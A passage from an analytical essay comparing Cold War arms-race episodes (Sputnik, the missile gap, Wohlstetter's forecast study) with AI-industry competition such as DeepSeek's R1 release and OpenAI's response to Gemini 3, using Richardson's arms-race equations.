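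The United States came second partly by choice. Its satellite project, Vanguard, used separate rockets so that it would not interfere with military missile work, which had higher priority. Eisenhower told reporters on 9 October that combining the two programmes could have put an American satellite in orbit already. His government also saw an advantage in coming second. It planned to use satellites for reconnaissance, so it wanted to establish that they may fly over any country, and no government had protested when Sputnik did so. According to NASA, Quarles had remarked on 8 October that the Russians had unintentionally done the United States "a good turn".

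The first official reaction was to change nothing. Detlev Bronk, president of the National Academy of Sciences, worried that American scientists would be drawn into a race to do everything before the Russians did. Eisenhower told the council that the country had a good plan and would stick to it, and the council recorded the importance of keeping to the existing satellite programme.

### How the press and Congress took it

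Most of Congress and nearly all journalists had not seen any of the intelligence. The CIA had briefed only a small circle of senior members, and Ryan and Keeley found no record that it mentioned the satellite estimate when it briefed the main committees on missiles and defence. William Minshall, a Republican congressman from Ohio, accused the agency of being "asleep at the switch". Senator Stuart Symington, a Democrat, demanded a special session of Congress, a "missile czar" and an end to the ceiling on defence spending. The New York Times mentioned Sputnik in 279 articles between 6 and 31 October, according to Wikipedia's *Sputnik crisis*.

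It is less clear how far the alarm spread. NASA's history of the period describes some Americans going outside to look for the satellite and others staying in to watch the first episode of a television comedy. Some historians think that most people never panicked, and that the crisis came mainly from politicians, journalists and others who had something to gain from it.

The Soviet missile test in August caused much less uproar than Sputnik did in October, though it mattered more for American security. On 26 August the Soviet news agency announced that the country had flown an intercontinental missile and could now reach any part of the world. Three days later a congressional subcommittee asked the CIA for a briefing, and the agency could neither confirm nor deny the claim. The Soviets had much the same rocket in both months, but Americans could dismiss the August announcement as a boast.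 They could not do that in October, when the satellite was overhead and amateurs could pick up its signal on a radio.

This is fairly good evidence that people reacted to the demonstration and not to the underlying capability. It isn't conclusive, because a first satellite is an achievement in its own right and the August claim may have prepared people to take the October launch more seriously.

People also believed more about Sputnik than the launch had shown. At the council meeting, Eisenhower complained about a newspaper story in which two supposed intelligence men claimed that Sputnik was photographing the United States. Quarles thought the claim was groundless.

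Eisenhower knew from U-2 spy plane photographs that the Soviets were not far ahead in developing intercontinental missiles. He chose not to reveal this, although it might have calmed people. The reaction was therefore weakest among the people with the best information and strongest among people with little, including some members of Congress who voted on the budget.

### What the launch caused and what was already planned

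Within a year of Sputnik's launch, the United States had created ARPA, a defence agency for advanced research, and NASA, a civilian space agency. It had also passed the National Defense Education Act, which funded student loans and the teaching of science and foreign languages. DocsTeach, a teaching site of the US National Archives, attributes this act and the law that founded NASA to concern about competition with the Soviet Union. According to *The Sputnik vs. DeepSeek Moment*, a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, funding for the National Science Foundation tripled in a year and eventually grew more than tenfold, NASA's budget rose to nearly 5% of federal spending, and total research and development rose to well over 10%.

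Some of this was already under way before Sputnik, most clearly the missile programme. Eisenhower told the council that the United States had begun an all-out effort on ballistic missiles after a committee under James Killian reported to it in 1955. By October 1957 the country had successfully launched a missile with a range of 3,500 miles. Missile spending rose after Sputnik, but much of the increase would have come anyway as these programmes moved from testing to production. Eisenhower at first meant to hold total defence spending at about $38 billion a year.

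Sputnik changed the timing of the first American satellite, which the United States launched with a capability it already had. The Vanguard team had already planned to test its first three-stage rocket in December 1957, but the rocket exploded on the launch pad. Meanwhile, the government had allowed an Army group to try with a rocket derived from a military missile. That group put Explorer 1 into orbit on 31 January 1958, less than four months after Sputnik. It could do this quickly because it had developed most of the rocket before Sputnik flew.

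The science and education programmes look much more like a pace reaction, because they barely appear in the plans of early October. At the council meeting, Arthur Larson, who ran the government's information agency, asked whether the country had any plan to put a person in orbit or reach the moon before the Russians. Eisenhower replied that the United States could not build a vast programme of basic research in unknown areas and try to outdo the Russians in each of them. Within a year the country had a space agency and was spending far more on science. The tripling of the science foundation's funding is probably the best measure of the reaction, since it was large and came soon after Sputnik, although the foundation was young and its budget was already growing.

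NASA's 5% share is weaker evidence of Sputnik's effect, because Sputnik was only one of several events that contributed to it. The share peaked in the mid-1960s, after the Soviets put the first man in orbit in April 1961 and President Kennedy set the goal of a moon landing that May. In March 1958, Eisenhower's science advisers were still recommending a cautious pace in space, according to the NASA historians' introduction to the National Security Council minutes of December 1957.

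### What DeepSeek had published by December 2024

DeepSeek, which grew out of the Chinese investment fund High-Flyer, caused alarm in January 2025 with its reasoning model R1 and a remarkably low training cost of about $5.6 million. The cost figure was for an earlier model, V3, and DeepSeek had published it a month before in the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). Training V3 took 2.788 million GPU hours on Nvidia's H800 chips, which comes to $5.576 million at an assumed rental price of $2 per GPU hour. DeepSeek cautioned in the report that this covered only the final training run and left out earlier research and experiments.

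V3 was cheap partly because it uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) for any one piece of text. DeepSeek reported that V3 performed about as well as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which were among the best models OpenAI and Anthropic sold. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) compares V3 with Llama 3.1 405B, an open model from Meta that performed no better and took 30.84 million hours to train on superior chips, about eleven times as long as V3.

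The figure is plausible, though some people doubted it. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) applies standard formulas for training cost to V3's published size and training data, and gets about 2.5 million chip hours, close to the reported 2.8 million. The formulas give a cost of $2.9 million rather than $5.6 million, mainly because they use a lower price for computing. V3 was therefore consistent with the known relation between a model's size, its data and its cost. An expert who read the report in December could have checked the figure in about an hour.

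The V3 report also revealed that R1 was coming, since it described how DeepSeek had used a model from its "R1 series" to improve V3's reasoning. A careful reader knew before the new year that DeepSeek had a working reasoning model and could train a strong model cheaply.

### What R1 added

DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025. It was new in three respects, and cost was not one of them.

R1 performed at about the level of OpenAI's o1. Unlike OpenAI, DeepSeek also described how it had trained its model. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the researchers started from the V3 base model and gave it problems whose answers a program could check, without showing it how to reason. The model wrote 16 answers to each problem, the program scored them, and training made the answers that scored above the group's average more likely. An early version called R1-Zero improved from 15.6% to 77.9% on a difficult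 mathematics competition over 10,400 training steps. R1 itself went through further stages of training, mostly to make its reasoning readable and to improve it at ordinary tasks.

DeepSeek also published R1's weights, the model's learned parameters, under a licence that let anyone use and modify them. Other developers could run the model on their own machines and study how it worked. This may have mattered more to them than the surprise, because rivals can use a published method whether or not it surprised them. RUSI's *What Would a ‘Sputnik Moment’ for US–China AI Competition Look Like?*, a commentary from a British defence institute, doubted that the method was very new to Western companies, since they already knew and had experimented with many of DeepSeek's techniques. But it also expected them to build on DeepSeek's work, with more computing power than DeepSeek had.

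### The fall in Nvidia's shares

On 27 January, a week after DeepSeek released R1, shares in Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used to train AI, fell by 17%, according to CSIS's *DeepSeek's Latest Breakthrough Is Redefining AI Race*. RUSI put the day's loss across American technology shares at $1 trillion. Froman (2025) noted in *DeepSeek*, a round-up of views from the Council on Foreign Relations, that prices recovered part of the loss within the week.

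The delay is hard to explain if investors were reacting to capability as soon as it became public. RUSI gave two reasons for the panic: good models needed less computing power than investors had assumed, and American companies faced stronger Chinese competition. The first had been public for a month, in a cost table in a technical report that reached specialists, and the second for at least a week. On 27 January itself, DeepSeek's free app reached a general audience, becoming the most downloaded in the US App Store, ahead of ChatGPT. The Pragmatic Engineer, a newsletter for software developers, attributed the app's popularity to an update that let people use R1.

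Press reports that day mixed old and new facts. Goldman (2025), in *DeepSeek just flipped the AI script in favor of open-source*, reported that the model DeepSeek had unveiled the week before rivalled o1, was free, and, according to DeepSeek, had cost far less. Anyone who had missed V3 learned all of this at once and was more surprised as a result.

In the numerical example, a surprise always makes the rival build more. DeepSeek's surprise, however, was about cost. Investors sold Nvidia because they thought cheaper training would reduce demand for chips. CSIS argued that it would instead bring in more projects and raise total demand, as more efficient steam engines had once led people to burn more coal. The same demonstration could therefore lead rivals to buy more chips or fewer, and its size alone does not determine which.

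### How OpenAI, Meta and the US government responded

OpenAI seems to be a textbook example of a developer changing its release timing in reaction to R1. Sam Altman, its chief executive, called R1 impressive and added, "We will pull up some releases", BGR reported. On 31 January OpenAI released o3-mini, a small and cheap reasoning model. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI makes its o3-mini reasoning model generally available* (2025) repeated Wired's claim that OpenAI had brought the date forward because of R1.

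OpenAI's earlier statements make this doubtful. When Altman announced the o3 models in December, he said o3-mini would come out around the end of January, according to Quartz. On 17 January, three days before R1, he said the model was final and would launch in a couple of weeks, which would be about 31 January (Babu, 2025, *OpenAI finalizes 'o3 mini' reasoning AI model version, to launch it soon*). OpenAI (2025) also noted on the release page that it had previewed the model in December.

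Wired's account could still be true. Companies often miss the dates they announce, so R1 may have prevented a delay, or OpenAI may have privately planned to release on a later day. In either case, R1 would have moved the release by days or perhaps a few weeks. It cannot have affected how OpenAI developed the model, which was complete before R1 appeared.

DeepSeek had a clearer effect on how OpenAI thought about openness. At the end of January, Altman said that OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" and needed a different open-source strategy, according to Fortune's *Sam Altman says OpenAI is ‘on the wrong side of history’* (2025). OpenAI released two open-weight models that August. R1 was probably one of the reasons, though Meta and other Chinese developers had also been publishing weights for some time. This was a change in the kind of release, and it provides little evidence about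 the pace of releases.

A pace reaction would show up in spending, but the large commitments came too early for DeepSeek to explain them. OpenAI's Stargate project, a plan to invest $500 billion in data centres, became public on 21 January, the day after R1, and a project of that size takes much longer than a day to arrange. Meta announced on 24 January that it would invest $60 billion to $65 billion in 2025. It had perhaps noticed R1 by then, but a budget of this kind takes months to prepare. Meta confirmed the plan on 29 January, two days after the share fall, so the shock did not persuade it to spend less. It is much harder to tell whether R1 led any of these companies to spend more in later years, because revenue and customer demand were growing at the same time.

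Researchers may have changed direction without a change in budgets. R1's training method was public, simple and evidently effective, so laboratories that had been trying to reproduce o1 by other means had a reason to switch. Academics were among the most excited. Sebastian Mallaby, one of the fellows Froman consulted, had dinner with machine learning scientists and reported that they hoped cheap training would let them test ideas they couldn't afford to try before. If it did, R1 sped up the work of some people who had not been in the race.

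In Washington, both sides of the argument over existing US restrictions on advanced chip sales to China used R1 as evidence. Rush Doshi, another of the Council's fellows, described one camp that believed DeepSeek had secretly used restricted chips, so the controls still mattered, and another that believed it had innovated around them, so the controls were a mistake. RUSI pointed out that DeepSeek had obtained its H800 chips before the controls on them took effect in October 2023, so R1 was a poor test of those controls either way. President Trump called R1 a wake-up call for American industry. His administration restricted sales of a weaker Nvidia chip to China in April 2025 and agreed in July to let them resume, so its policy is hard to describe as a steady response to DeepSeek.

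### How far behind the frontier DeepSeek was

If R1 had been a leap in Chinese capability, later measurements should show the gap to the American frontier closing suddenly around January 2025. Release dates give a rough measure of that gap. V3 matched GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet six to seven months after those models came out, and R1 matched o1 four months after OpenAI's first o1 release. But OpenAI had already shown o3, which outperformed o1, in December 2024, so R1 trailed the best publicly known model.

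Epoch AI later measured the gap with an index that combines many benchmarks. It estimated that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with gaps ranging from four to fourteen months. DeepSeek's lag in the winter of 2024–25 was therefore typical or slightly shorter than usual, and no Chinese model took the lead afterwards in the period Epoch AI studied.

This fits the pattern in the table at the start, where capability climbs steadily and belief jumps. CSIS wrote that R1 showed the gap was narrower than people had assumed, which is a change in what people knew. It also reported that three other Chinese laboratories announced models around the same time and claimed the models matched o1. CSIS suspected, without offering evidence, that the Chinese government had coordinated the announcements. Steady progress across an industry could also bring several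 laboratories to a similar level in the same month.

The measurements compare released models, so they reveal little about what each side had in private. A gap that stays constant in months can also be growing in capability, if progress at the frontier is speeding up.

### Was it a Sputnik moment?

Commentators began calling R1 a "Sputnik moment" within days, mostly meaning that it should alarm Americans into investing more. Several analysts objected that the alarm was out of proportion. Froman described some who cautioned against taking DeepSeek's cost claims at face value. RUSI saw few meaningful parallels and reserved the term for China actually surpassing the United States. It thought this could happen through an approach to AI that the Americans had neglected. It could also happen slowly, if China proved better at using cheap models in its economy, in which case there might be no single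 moment to notice.

CSIS gave two other reasons for rejecting the comparison. DeepSeek depended on American chips, whereas the Soviets had built Sputnik largely without American help. AI competition also proceeds by repeated small advances, whereas the first satellite was a single demonstration. The point about chips is sound, and it makes R1 weaker evidence of independent Chinese strength. The second contrast is less convincing because Sputnik was also one step in a series. Dulles told the council in October 1957 to expect more Soviet satellites, and the Soviets had spoken of launching between six and thirteen. Sputnik seemed unique because few Americans had been following the earlier steps.

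These objections concern capability, but Sputnik's own significance on that measure was doubtful. The Soviets led in launching satellites and in some kinds of rocketry, but Eisenhower had reason to believe that they had no large lead in missiles. Sputnik was important because of how Americans responded, and Marginal Revolution argued that their response to R1 was very different. After 1957 the United States multiplied its spending on science and welcomed foreign talent. In 2025, the post complained, the administration proposed to cut the National Science Foundation by 56% and the National Institutes of Health, which fund medical research, by nearly 40%, while raising tariffs and driving foreign scientists away.

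The contrast is real, but the comparison exaggerates it in favor of 1957 because it sets a decade of enacted budgets against a few months of presidential proposals, which Congress does not have to pass. The cuts had domestic political causes and were not a response to DeepSeek. The post also acknowledged that large technology companies spent more than $200 billion a year on research and development, which exceeded the whole federal research budget. The government paid for almost everything that went into space in 1957, whereas private companies paid for almost all frontier AI in 2025, so a weak public response is compatible with a large total effort.

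The difference in who pays also helps explain why the two shocks had such different effects. Sputnik surprised Congress, which controlled the money and overrode an administration that had known what was coming. R1 mostly surprised investors and the public. The people deciding how fast to build AI were at rival developers, and many of them had probably read the V3 report in December 2024, so they were less surprised and largely kept to their plans.

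Investors have some power over developers, much as Congress had over Eisenhower. A lasting fall in share prices would have made data centres harder to finance, while a lasting fear of Chinese competition might have made it easier. But prices began to recover that week, before either could develop. The public's astonishment is therefore a poor guide for a developer trying to judge how much a release will make rivals speed up. Rivals may already have adjusted when the first technical report came out, and if they started building more then, it would be easy to miss because nobody was watching for it.

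## Reaction to an estimate: the missile gap and OpenAI's 2025 code red

Sputnik showed Americans a real Soviet capability, but rivals usually have to estimate what the other has from partial evidence, and their estimates can stay wrong for years. Between 1957 and 1961, many Americans believed that the Soviet Union was about to take a large lead in intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs), which can carry a nuclear warhead from one continent to another. They called this lead the missile gap, and it turned out not to exist.

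### What a wrong estimate does in Richardson's equations

Suppose that Y has y units of arms, but X believes it has y + e, where e is the error. X reacts to what it believes, so its equation becomes

dx/dt = k(y + e) − ax + g.

Y's equation stays the same. While the error lasts, it adds ke to X's rate of building, just as an increase of ke in X's independent drive would. In a stable race, X ends up with bke/(ab − kl) more than it would have without the error, and Y with lke/(ab − kl) more.

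In the stable example used earlier, both reaction coefficients are 0.5, the other coefficients are 1, and each side has 2 units. If X overestimates Y by 1 unit, X settles at 2.67. Y responds to X's real increase and settles at 2.33, so it has built a third of the extra unit that X imagined. Reacting to a false gap therefore makes it partly real, and the officials who warned of it can cite Y's growth as proof that they were right. If both sides overestimate each other by 1 unit, each settles at 3, the amount the other wrongly thought it had at the start.

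A constant error cannot turn a stable race into a runaway one, because it only adds to the independent drive. In the runaway example, where the reaction coefficients are 1.2, the same error eventually makes the race reach any given level about 1.8 time units sooner but doesn't change its growth rate. An error that grows with the rival's arms is more dangerous. If X believes Y has m times its actual arms, X's reaction coefficient effectively becomes mk. The stable race then runs away if m is more than 4 for X alone, or more than 2 for both sides.

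Errors also matter if rivals react only to the gap between them. With accurate information, this rivalry adds nothing to the combined total, and both sides in the earlier example settle at 1 unit. If the strength of the rivalry is 0.5 and X wrongly thinks Y has 1 unit more than it has, X settles at 1.375 and Y at 1.125. X builds more because it thinks it is behind, which puts it ahead, so Y builds more to catch up.

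If time is measured in years and X discovers and corrects its mistake after four, the equations predict that X will have added 0.60 units by then and Y will have added 0.27. Each then has more than it wants, so both cut back, and after another four years each is within 0.06 units of its original level. A government that behaved like X would therefore undo most of its build-up after learning the truth.

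### The forecasts of 1957

In the CIA's *The Soviet ICBM Program* (1957), a special estimate produced two months after Sputnik, American intelligence agencies expected the Soviets to have their first ten ICBMs ready for use between mid-1958 and mid-1959. They had previously expected this in 1960 or 1961, according to the CIA's *Soviet ICBM and Other Ballistic Missiles*. They now thought the Soviets could probably have 100 missiles about a year after the first ten, and 500 after two or at most three years, which meant between mid-1960 and mid-1962. Air Force intelligence expected 500 in 1960, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny*.

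The agencies had little direct evidence for such numbers. The Soviets had launched four large rockets from their new test range at Tyuratam, two of them carrying satellites. The intelligence chief of the Joint Staff thought the other two had mainly been rehearsals for the satellite launches, so the real ICBM tests had not yet begun. The agencies had defined 500 missiles as a "substantial" capability, a definition they admitted was arbitrary, and then estimated how soon Soviet factories and crews could reach it, not whether Soviet leaders intended to.

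The forecasts frightened people because American nuclear forces were concentrated in few places. The columnist Joseph Alsop, who claimed to have invented the phrase "missile gap", wrote in a comment printed with Albert Wohlstetter's *Rivals, But No "Race"* (1974) that American strategic forces presented only about 50 targets and that the country had no system to warn of a missile attack. He remembered the forecast as about 150 Soviet ICBMs by 1961, or three for every target, which might have been enough to destroy most American bombers on the ground.

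At about the same time, Eisenhower received a secret report from a committee under Rowan Gaither, which he had asked to study early warning and the protection of civilians. Alsop recalled that Robert Lovett, a former secretary of defense who had worked on the report, compared the experience to "looking into the abyss and seeing Hell at the bottom". The press soon learned of the Gaither Report, and Democrats used it to attack the administration.

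Eisenhower reacted much less. Alsop complained that the president kept his ceiling on defence spending and did very little about either the forecast or the Gaither Report. The official estimate therefore differed from what the president believed, and he set the budget. A model with a single number for "what X believes" leaves out that difference.

### The forecasts of 1960

By February 1960 the predicted missiles had not appeared, and the agencies had reduced their forecast. *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Attack Through Mid-1964*, published by the State Department's Office of the Historian, put the Soviet force at 35 missiles on launchers in mid-1960 and 140 to 200 in mid-1961. The agencies found no sign of a crash programme. Air Force intelligence agreed with the 1961 figure but expected 880 missiles on launchers by mid-1964, while the other agencies expected at least 350.

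The agencies re-examined all their evidence that summer. In *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack Through Mid-1965*, also from the Office of the Historian, they admitted that they could not positively identify any operational launch site outside the test range. They had no direct evidence of how fast the Soviets were producing missiles. They therefore drew up three possible Soviet programmes, leading to 200, 400 or 700 launchers by mid-1963. The Army and Navy chose 200, the director of the CIA 400, and the Air Force 700.

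The Army's intelligence chief made the best objection. Analysts had looked for Soviet launch sites and trained missile troops and found none. He thought this absence was itself evidence, and argued that dismissing it as insufficient led to overestimates. His argument depended on how much of the Soviet Union the analysts had been able to search.

The table shows how many missiles American officials thought the Soviets would have on launchers in mid-1961. The August 1960 figures come from the CIA's *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961). The summer 1961 figures come from a document published by the Office of the Historian. That document already called the main estimate "probably too high".

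| Date of estimate | Main estimate | Highest view | Lowest view |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 1957 | 500 possible between mid-1960 and mid-1962 | – | – |
| February 1960 | 140–200 | 200 | 140 |
| August 1960 | 150 (CIA) | 200 (Air Force) | 50 (Army and Navy) |
| Summer 1961 | 50–100 | 125 | "a few" |
| September 1961 | 10–25 | about 50 (Air Force) | 10 |

### What the satellites found

American U-2 spy planes had photographed parts of the Soviet Union since 1956, but had not covered most of the country. Day's *Of myths and missiles* describes how Air Force generals used the incomplete coverage to insist that the missing missiles were in the unexamined territory. The Corona satellites, which photographed the ground from orbit and dropped the film back to Earth, gradually reduced that territory. The first successful mission flew in August 1960, but it took another year of photographs to settle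 the question.

On 21 September 1961, the agencies issued a new estimate, *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961), which the Office of the Historian has published. They put the Soviet force at 10 to 25 launchers and did not expect a marked increase in the next few months. The forecast of February 1960 had therefore been at least five times too high. The Air Force dissented and estimated about 50 launchers.

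Daniel Ellsberg, who advised the Pentagon on nuclear war planning at the time, later wrote that the Soviets had four ICBMs, an even lower number. His figure and the estimate count different things, so they do not contradict each other. The estimate gave a range because the agencies had good coverage of only a little more than half the likely areas. The low end allowed for a few launchers at the Tyuratam test range and at one operational complex, perhaps Plesetsk in northern Russia, while the high end allowed for other complexes that nobody had found.

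Nobody found them later either. *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Attack* (October 1963), again from the Office of the Historian, reported that the Soviets had deployed their first-generation ICBM at only one complex, with four launchers. That count covers regular operational sites and excludes the launchers at Tyuratam, which the estimate counted separately. A reasonable range for everything that might have been able to fire was 10 to 25. The Arms Control Association's figure of two ICBMs deployed by the end of 1960 is also consistent with the count of four, if the Soviets finished the other two in 1961.

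### Why the forecasts were wrong

The early forecasts described what the Soviets could build, but the public debate treated them as predictions. The Arms Control Association points out that people compared this possible Soviet force with the force the United States actually planned, which made a gap almost inevitable. In January 1960, Defense Secretary Thomas Gates told Congress that the government would now estimate the probable Soviet programme instead of a theoretical one.

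This change removed only part of the error, because the "probable" figure for mid-1961 was still 140 to 200. The remaining mistake was about what Soviet leaders wanted. Analysts had based their estimates partly on how many missiles the Soviets would need to destroy American bomber bases, and assumed they would build towards that number. The first Soviet ICBM was powerful but too cumbersome to deploy in large numbers. By 1961, American analysts believed that Soviet leaders had decided in about 1958 to build only a few and wait for a better missile. British analysts made more accurate ICBM estimates from much the same raw intelligence, which also suggests that the American assumptions were at fault.

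The estimates matched the interests of the services that made them. The Air Force, which would operate most of the new American missiles, estimated the largest Soviet force, while the Army and Navy, which competed with it for money, estimated the smallest. The analysts were not necessarily dishonest. Those in the Air Force also believed that the Soviets wanted decisive superiority, which was a reason to expect more missiles. But the evidence allowed any number from 200 to 700, so an analyst could have chosen the one that suited their service without making anything up.

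Higher estimates were politically useful at the time. In October 1960, while campaigning for president, John F. Kennedy said on television that the Soviets would be ahead in missiles in the early 1960s. Day shows that Allen Dulles of the CIA had briefed him on Soviet missiles on 23 July, although some accounts excuse Kennedy's claim by saying he had not seen the secret intelligence. When Kennedy asked how the United States stood in the missile race, Dulles referred him to the Defense Department. The briefing would not necessarily have corrected him, since the official forecasts were also far too high.

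Finally, the Soviets wanted to be overestimated. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, boasted that his factories were making missiles "like sausages". According to the Arms Control Association, he told his son that what mattered was that Americans believed in Soviet power. A bluff like this increases e in the equations. It may frighten X for a time, but X then builds more, and the bluffing side has to respond to real weapons.

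### American missiles after the gap disappeared

Kennedy had sped up the missile programmes soon after taking office in January 1961. He tripled the rate at which the country built Polaris submarines, which carry nuclear missiles, and doubled its capacity to produce Minuteman ICBMs. If he was responding to the estimated Soviet force, the collapse of the estimate in September should have led him to reverse at least some of these decisions.

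He did not. Two days after the new estimate, Defense Secretary Robert McNamara set out the forces he wanted for 1963 to 1967 in *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Kennedy*. For the next budget, he requested 100 Minutemen in protected silos, 50 mobile ones, six Polaris submarines and 92 bomber-launched missiles, according to *Memorandum from Maj. Smith to Gen. Taylor, October 21*. The United States eventually deployed 1,000 Minutemen.

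McNamara defended the programme as a hedge, because the Soviets had the factories to build a large force later. This concern was reasonable, since the September estimate projected 75 to 125 Soviet launchers by mid-1963. But when the evidence for a large Soviet force disappeared, the argument shifted to a force the Soviets might build later, and the American programme stayed much the same.

Taylor reported in *Memorandum from Gen. Taylor to President Kennedy, November 13* that the military departments and the Joint Chiefs of Staff had also proposed larger forces than McNamara wanted. McNamara had to defend his numbers against them and against critics who thought his forces too large. He did so by calculating what American forces could still destroy after a Soviet attack. Soviet missiles affected this calculation mainly by reducing how many American weapons would survive, so a smaller Soviet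 force did not lead to a proportionate cut.

A table in *Memorandum from Gordon to President Johnson, December 9* shows how little the last few hundred missiles added to that destruction. On the expected assumptions, 1,000 Minuteman missiles would help kill 160 million Soviet citizens, and 1,400 would raise this to 165 million. Even on pessimistic assumptions, 1,000 were enough to meet McNamara's targets of killing 30% of the population and destroying 50% of industry.

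The American build-up therefore did not behave like X in the equations. One explanation is that the error caused little of the build-up, which came mainly from new technology, the services' demands and a wish for secure forces. Another is that the error started the acceleration, but governments find it much easier to order missiles than to cancel them. Kennedy had also campaigned on American weakness, so cuts would have been embarrassing. These explanations are compatible, and the record does not show how many of the 1,000 Minutemen each accounts for.

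If X keeps what it built by mistake, Y's reaction lasts too. In the numerical example, X has 2.60 units when it discovers the error after four years, and if it never scraps any of them, Y settles at 2.30 instead of drifting back to 2. The Soviet Union built many missiles over the next decade. It had an estimated 1,527 ICBM launchers in October 1972, according to an intelligence document published by The Black Vault, an online archive. The CIA's *Soviet Strategic Force Development* attributes the growth in part to Soviet leaders' willingness to make sacrifices to match or exceed American missiles. This fits the model, but the Soviets had also wanted a larger force before the American acceleration and were waiting for a missile worth deploying in quantity.

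### Wohlstetter's count of later forecasts

The missile gap convinced many people that the United States always overestimates its rivals. The American nuclear strategist Albert Wohlstetter tested this belief in his 1974 paper *Is There A Strategic Arms Race?*, using the long-range forecasts of Soviet forces that secretaries of defense had given Congress each year from 1962 to 1971. He chose these over intelligence estimates because the secretaries had relied on them directly to justify their programmes. He excluded short-term forecasts that mostly counted launchers already under construction, leaving 51 forecasts to compare with actual Soviet deployments.

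Each forecast had a low and a high figure. In 49 of the 51 cases, the Soviets deployed more than the middle of the range, and in 42 they deployed more than the high figure. They never deployed less than the low figure. For ICBMs, the middle of the range averaged 67% of the actual number. A large share of those missiles already existed when the secretaries made their forecasts, so Wohlstetter also compared the predicted increase with the actual one. The actual increase averaged three times the predicted increase for ICBMs and about twice for submarine-launched missiles.

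The October 1963 intelligence estimate was also too low. It forecast 400 to 700 Soviet ICBM launchers by mid-1969, but the Soviets already had 720 by October 1967. Wohlstetter thought that forecasters had overcorrected out of embarrassment over the missile gap. Many Americans also believed that a few hundred missiles were enough to deter an attack, and assumed that the Soviets agreed.

Wohlstetter noted that during the missile gap, the United States expected too many Soviet ICBMs but too few of the shorter-range missiles that could reach Europe, and that by 1963 the two errors roughly cancelled out in number. The Soviets had given priority to Europe, while American analysts had assumed they would give priority to the United States.

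His count is strong evidence against constant overestimation, but the 51 forecasts are not independent tests. Later statements usually covered several years, so one wrong assumption could produce several wrong numbers. Another 25 of the forecasts concern bombers, where the usual mistake was to expect the Soviets to retire old aircraft sooner than they did. The count also begins in 1962, after the largest overestimates.

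Wohlstetter's second argument, that an overestimate need not lead to a larger reaction, challenges the algebra more directly. McNamara decided against a large missile defence system for American cities because he expected the Soviets to have too many missiles for it to stop. An underestimate can also encourage building. In the early 1950s, the United States planned expensive defences against bombers partly because influential studies had assumed that it would not face ICBMs before the late 1960s.

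In Richardson's equations, the reaction coefficient would have to change with the size of the threat, and it might become negative for some weapons. Knowing whether a side overestimated or underestimated its rival is then not enough to predict its reaction, which also depends on whether the rival's supposed strength makes the side's own weapon more useful or pointless.

### The replies to Wohlstetter

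Morton Halperin and Jeremy Stone, two supporters of arms control, replied in Foreign Policy, alongside Wohlstetter's second article, that he had attacked a claim serious analysts didn't make. They described a more complicated pattern, in which the United States was slow to believe that the Soviets could invent a weapon, too quick to assume that they could mass-produce it, and surprised again when they kept producing it for longer than expected. The missile gap is an example of the second stage, and most of the ICBM forecasts Wohlstetter examined are examples of the third.

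They also objected that he had counted missiles and ignored what the missiles could do. American officials had expected the Soviets to improve missile accuracy and to put several independently aimed warheads on each missile sooner than they did. Officials could therefore underestimate the number of missiles and still overestimate the threat. A similar problem arises in AI if an analyst counts a rival's model releases without measuring how good the models are.

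Halperin and Stone also argued that secret estimates don't determine how a country reacts. Officials can reveal some estimates and withhold others, so a threat can look large to Congress and the public even when the classified numbers are modest. The missile gap fits this argument well. The argument is a serious problem for Wohlstetter's test, but it would be more serious if he had used only intelligence estimates, because the secretaries presented the 51 forecasts he used to Congress to support their budgets.

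Paul Nitze, a former deputy secretary of defense who was sympathetic to Wohlstetter, described a large overestimate from the same decade. He recalled that American officials had once expected the Soviets to deploy about 2,000 long-range missile interceptors and another 6,000 to 8,000 short-range ones. By 1974 the Soviets had fewer than 100 long-range interceptors and no short-range ones. The high forecast was one reason the United States put multiple warheads on its missiles. Those warheads then helped persuade the Soviets that interceptors would not work, so the American response to the forecast made it less accurate.

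Alsop defended the decision to act on a high estimate even though the missile gap had proved false. In October 1960, by his count, about 30% of intelligence opinion still feared a gap. If that minority was right, the country might be destroyed, and he compared doing nothing to playing Russian roulette. People insure their houses against fires that are much less likely. The argument is sound as far as it goes, since a reaction to a mistaken estimate isn't necessarily a mistake. But an American build-up, unlike house insurance, can increase the risk, because a rival may build more in response.

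The most famous reply, Paul C. Warnke's "Apes on a Treadmill", accepted Wohlstetter's numbers. Warnke, a former defence official, argued that seeking an advantage in nuclear weapons was pointless because neither side could use one. *The Wohlstetter-Warnke Debate in Foreign Policy* (Warnke, 2019), a history of the exchange by his grandson, notes that he did not challenge Wohlstetter's scholarship. The count of ICBMs therefore held up fairly well, but there was still disagreement over whether it was the right measure of the threat and whether it mattered.

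### Gemini 3 and OpenAI's code red

AI developers also have to estimate what a rival's progress will mean for them. Google released Gemini 3 on 18 November 2025, and it beat OpenAI's best public model on many standard benchmarks. On 1 December, Sam Altman declared a "code red" in a memo to OpenAI's staff, a phrase Google had used about ChatGPT in 2022. According to reports in The Information and the Wall Street Journal, he wanted staff to focus on making ChatGPT faster, more reliable and more personal. He postponed other work, including advertising and AI agents for shopping and health.

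OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on 11 December, ten days after the memo and 23 days after Gemini 3. Despite the timing, OpenAI said that the model was not a direct result of the memo. Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications business, told reporters that the code red had helped focus the company's resources, but that the model had been in development for many months. This is plausible, because ten days is far too short to develop a frontier model. The memo reportedly mentioned a reasoning model, due the following week, that was ahead of Gemini 3 in OpenAI's internal tests.

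GPT-5.2 is therefore poor evidence of a pace reaction, but a timing reaction remains possible. The Wall Street Journal reported that executives overruled some employees who had asked for more time to improve the model. If so, pressure from Google may have kept OpenAI from delaying the release, even if it did not bring the planned date forward. Moving staff from advertising to ChatGPT was a clearer reaction, though making a product faster and more reliable does not necessarily advance the capability frontier.

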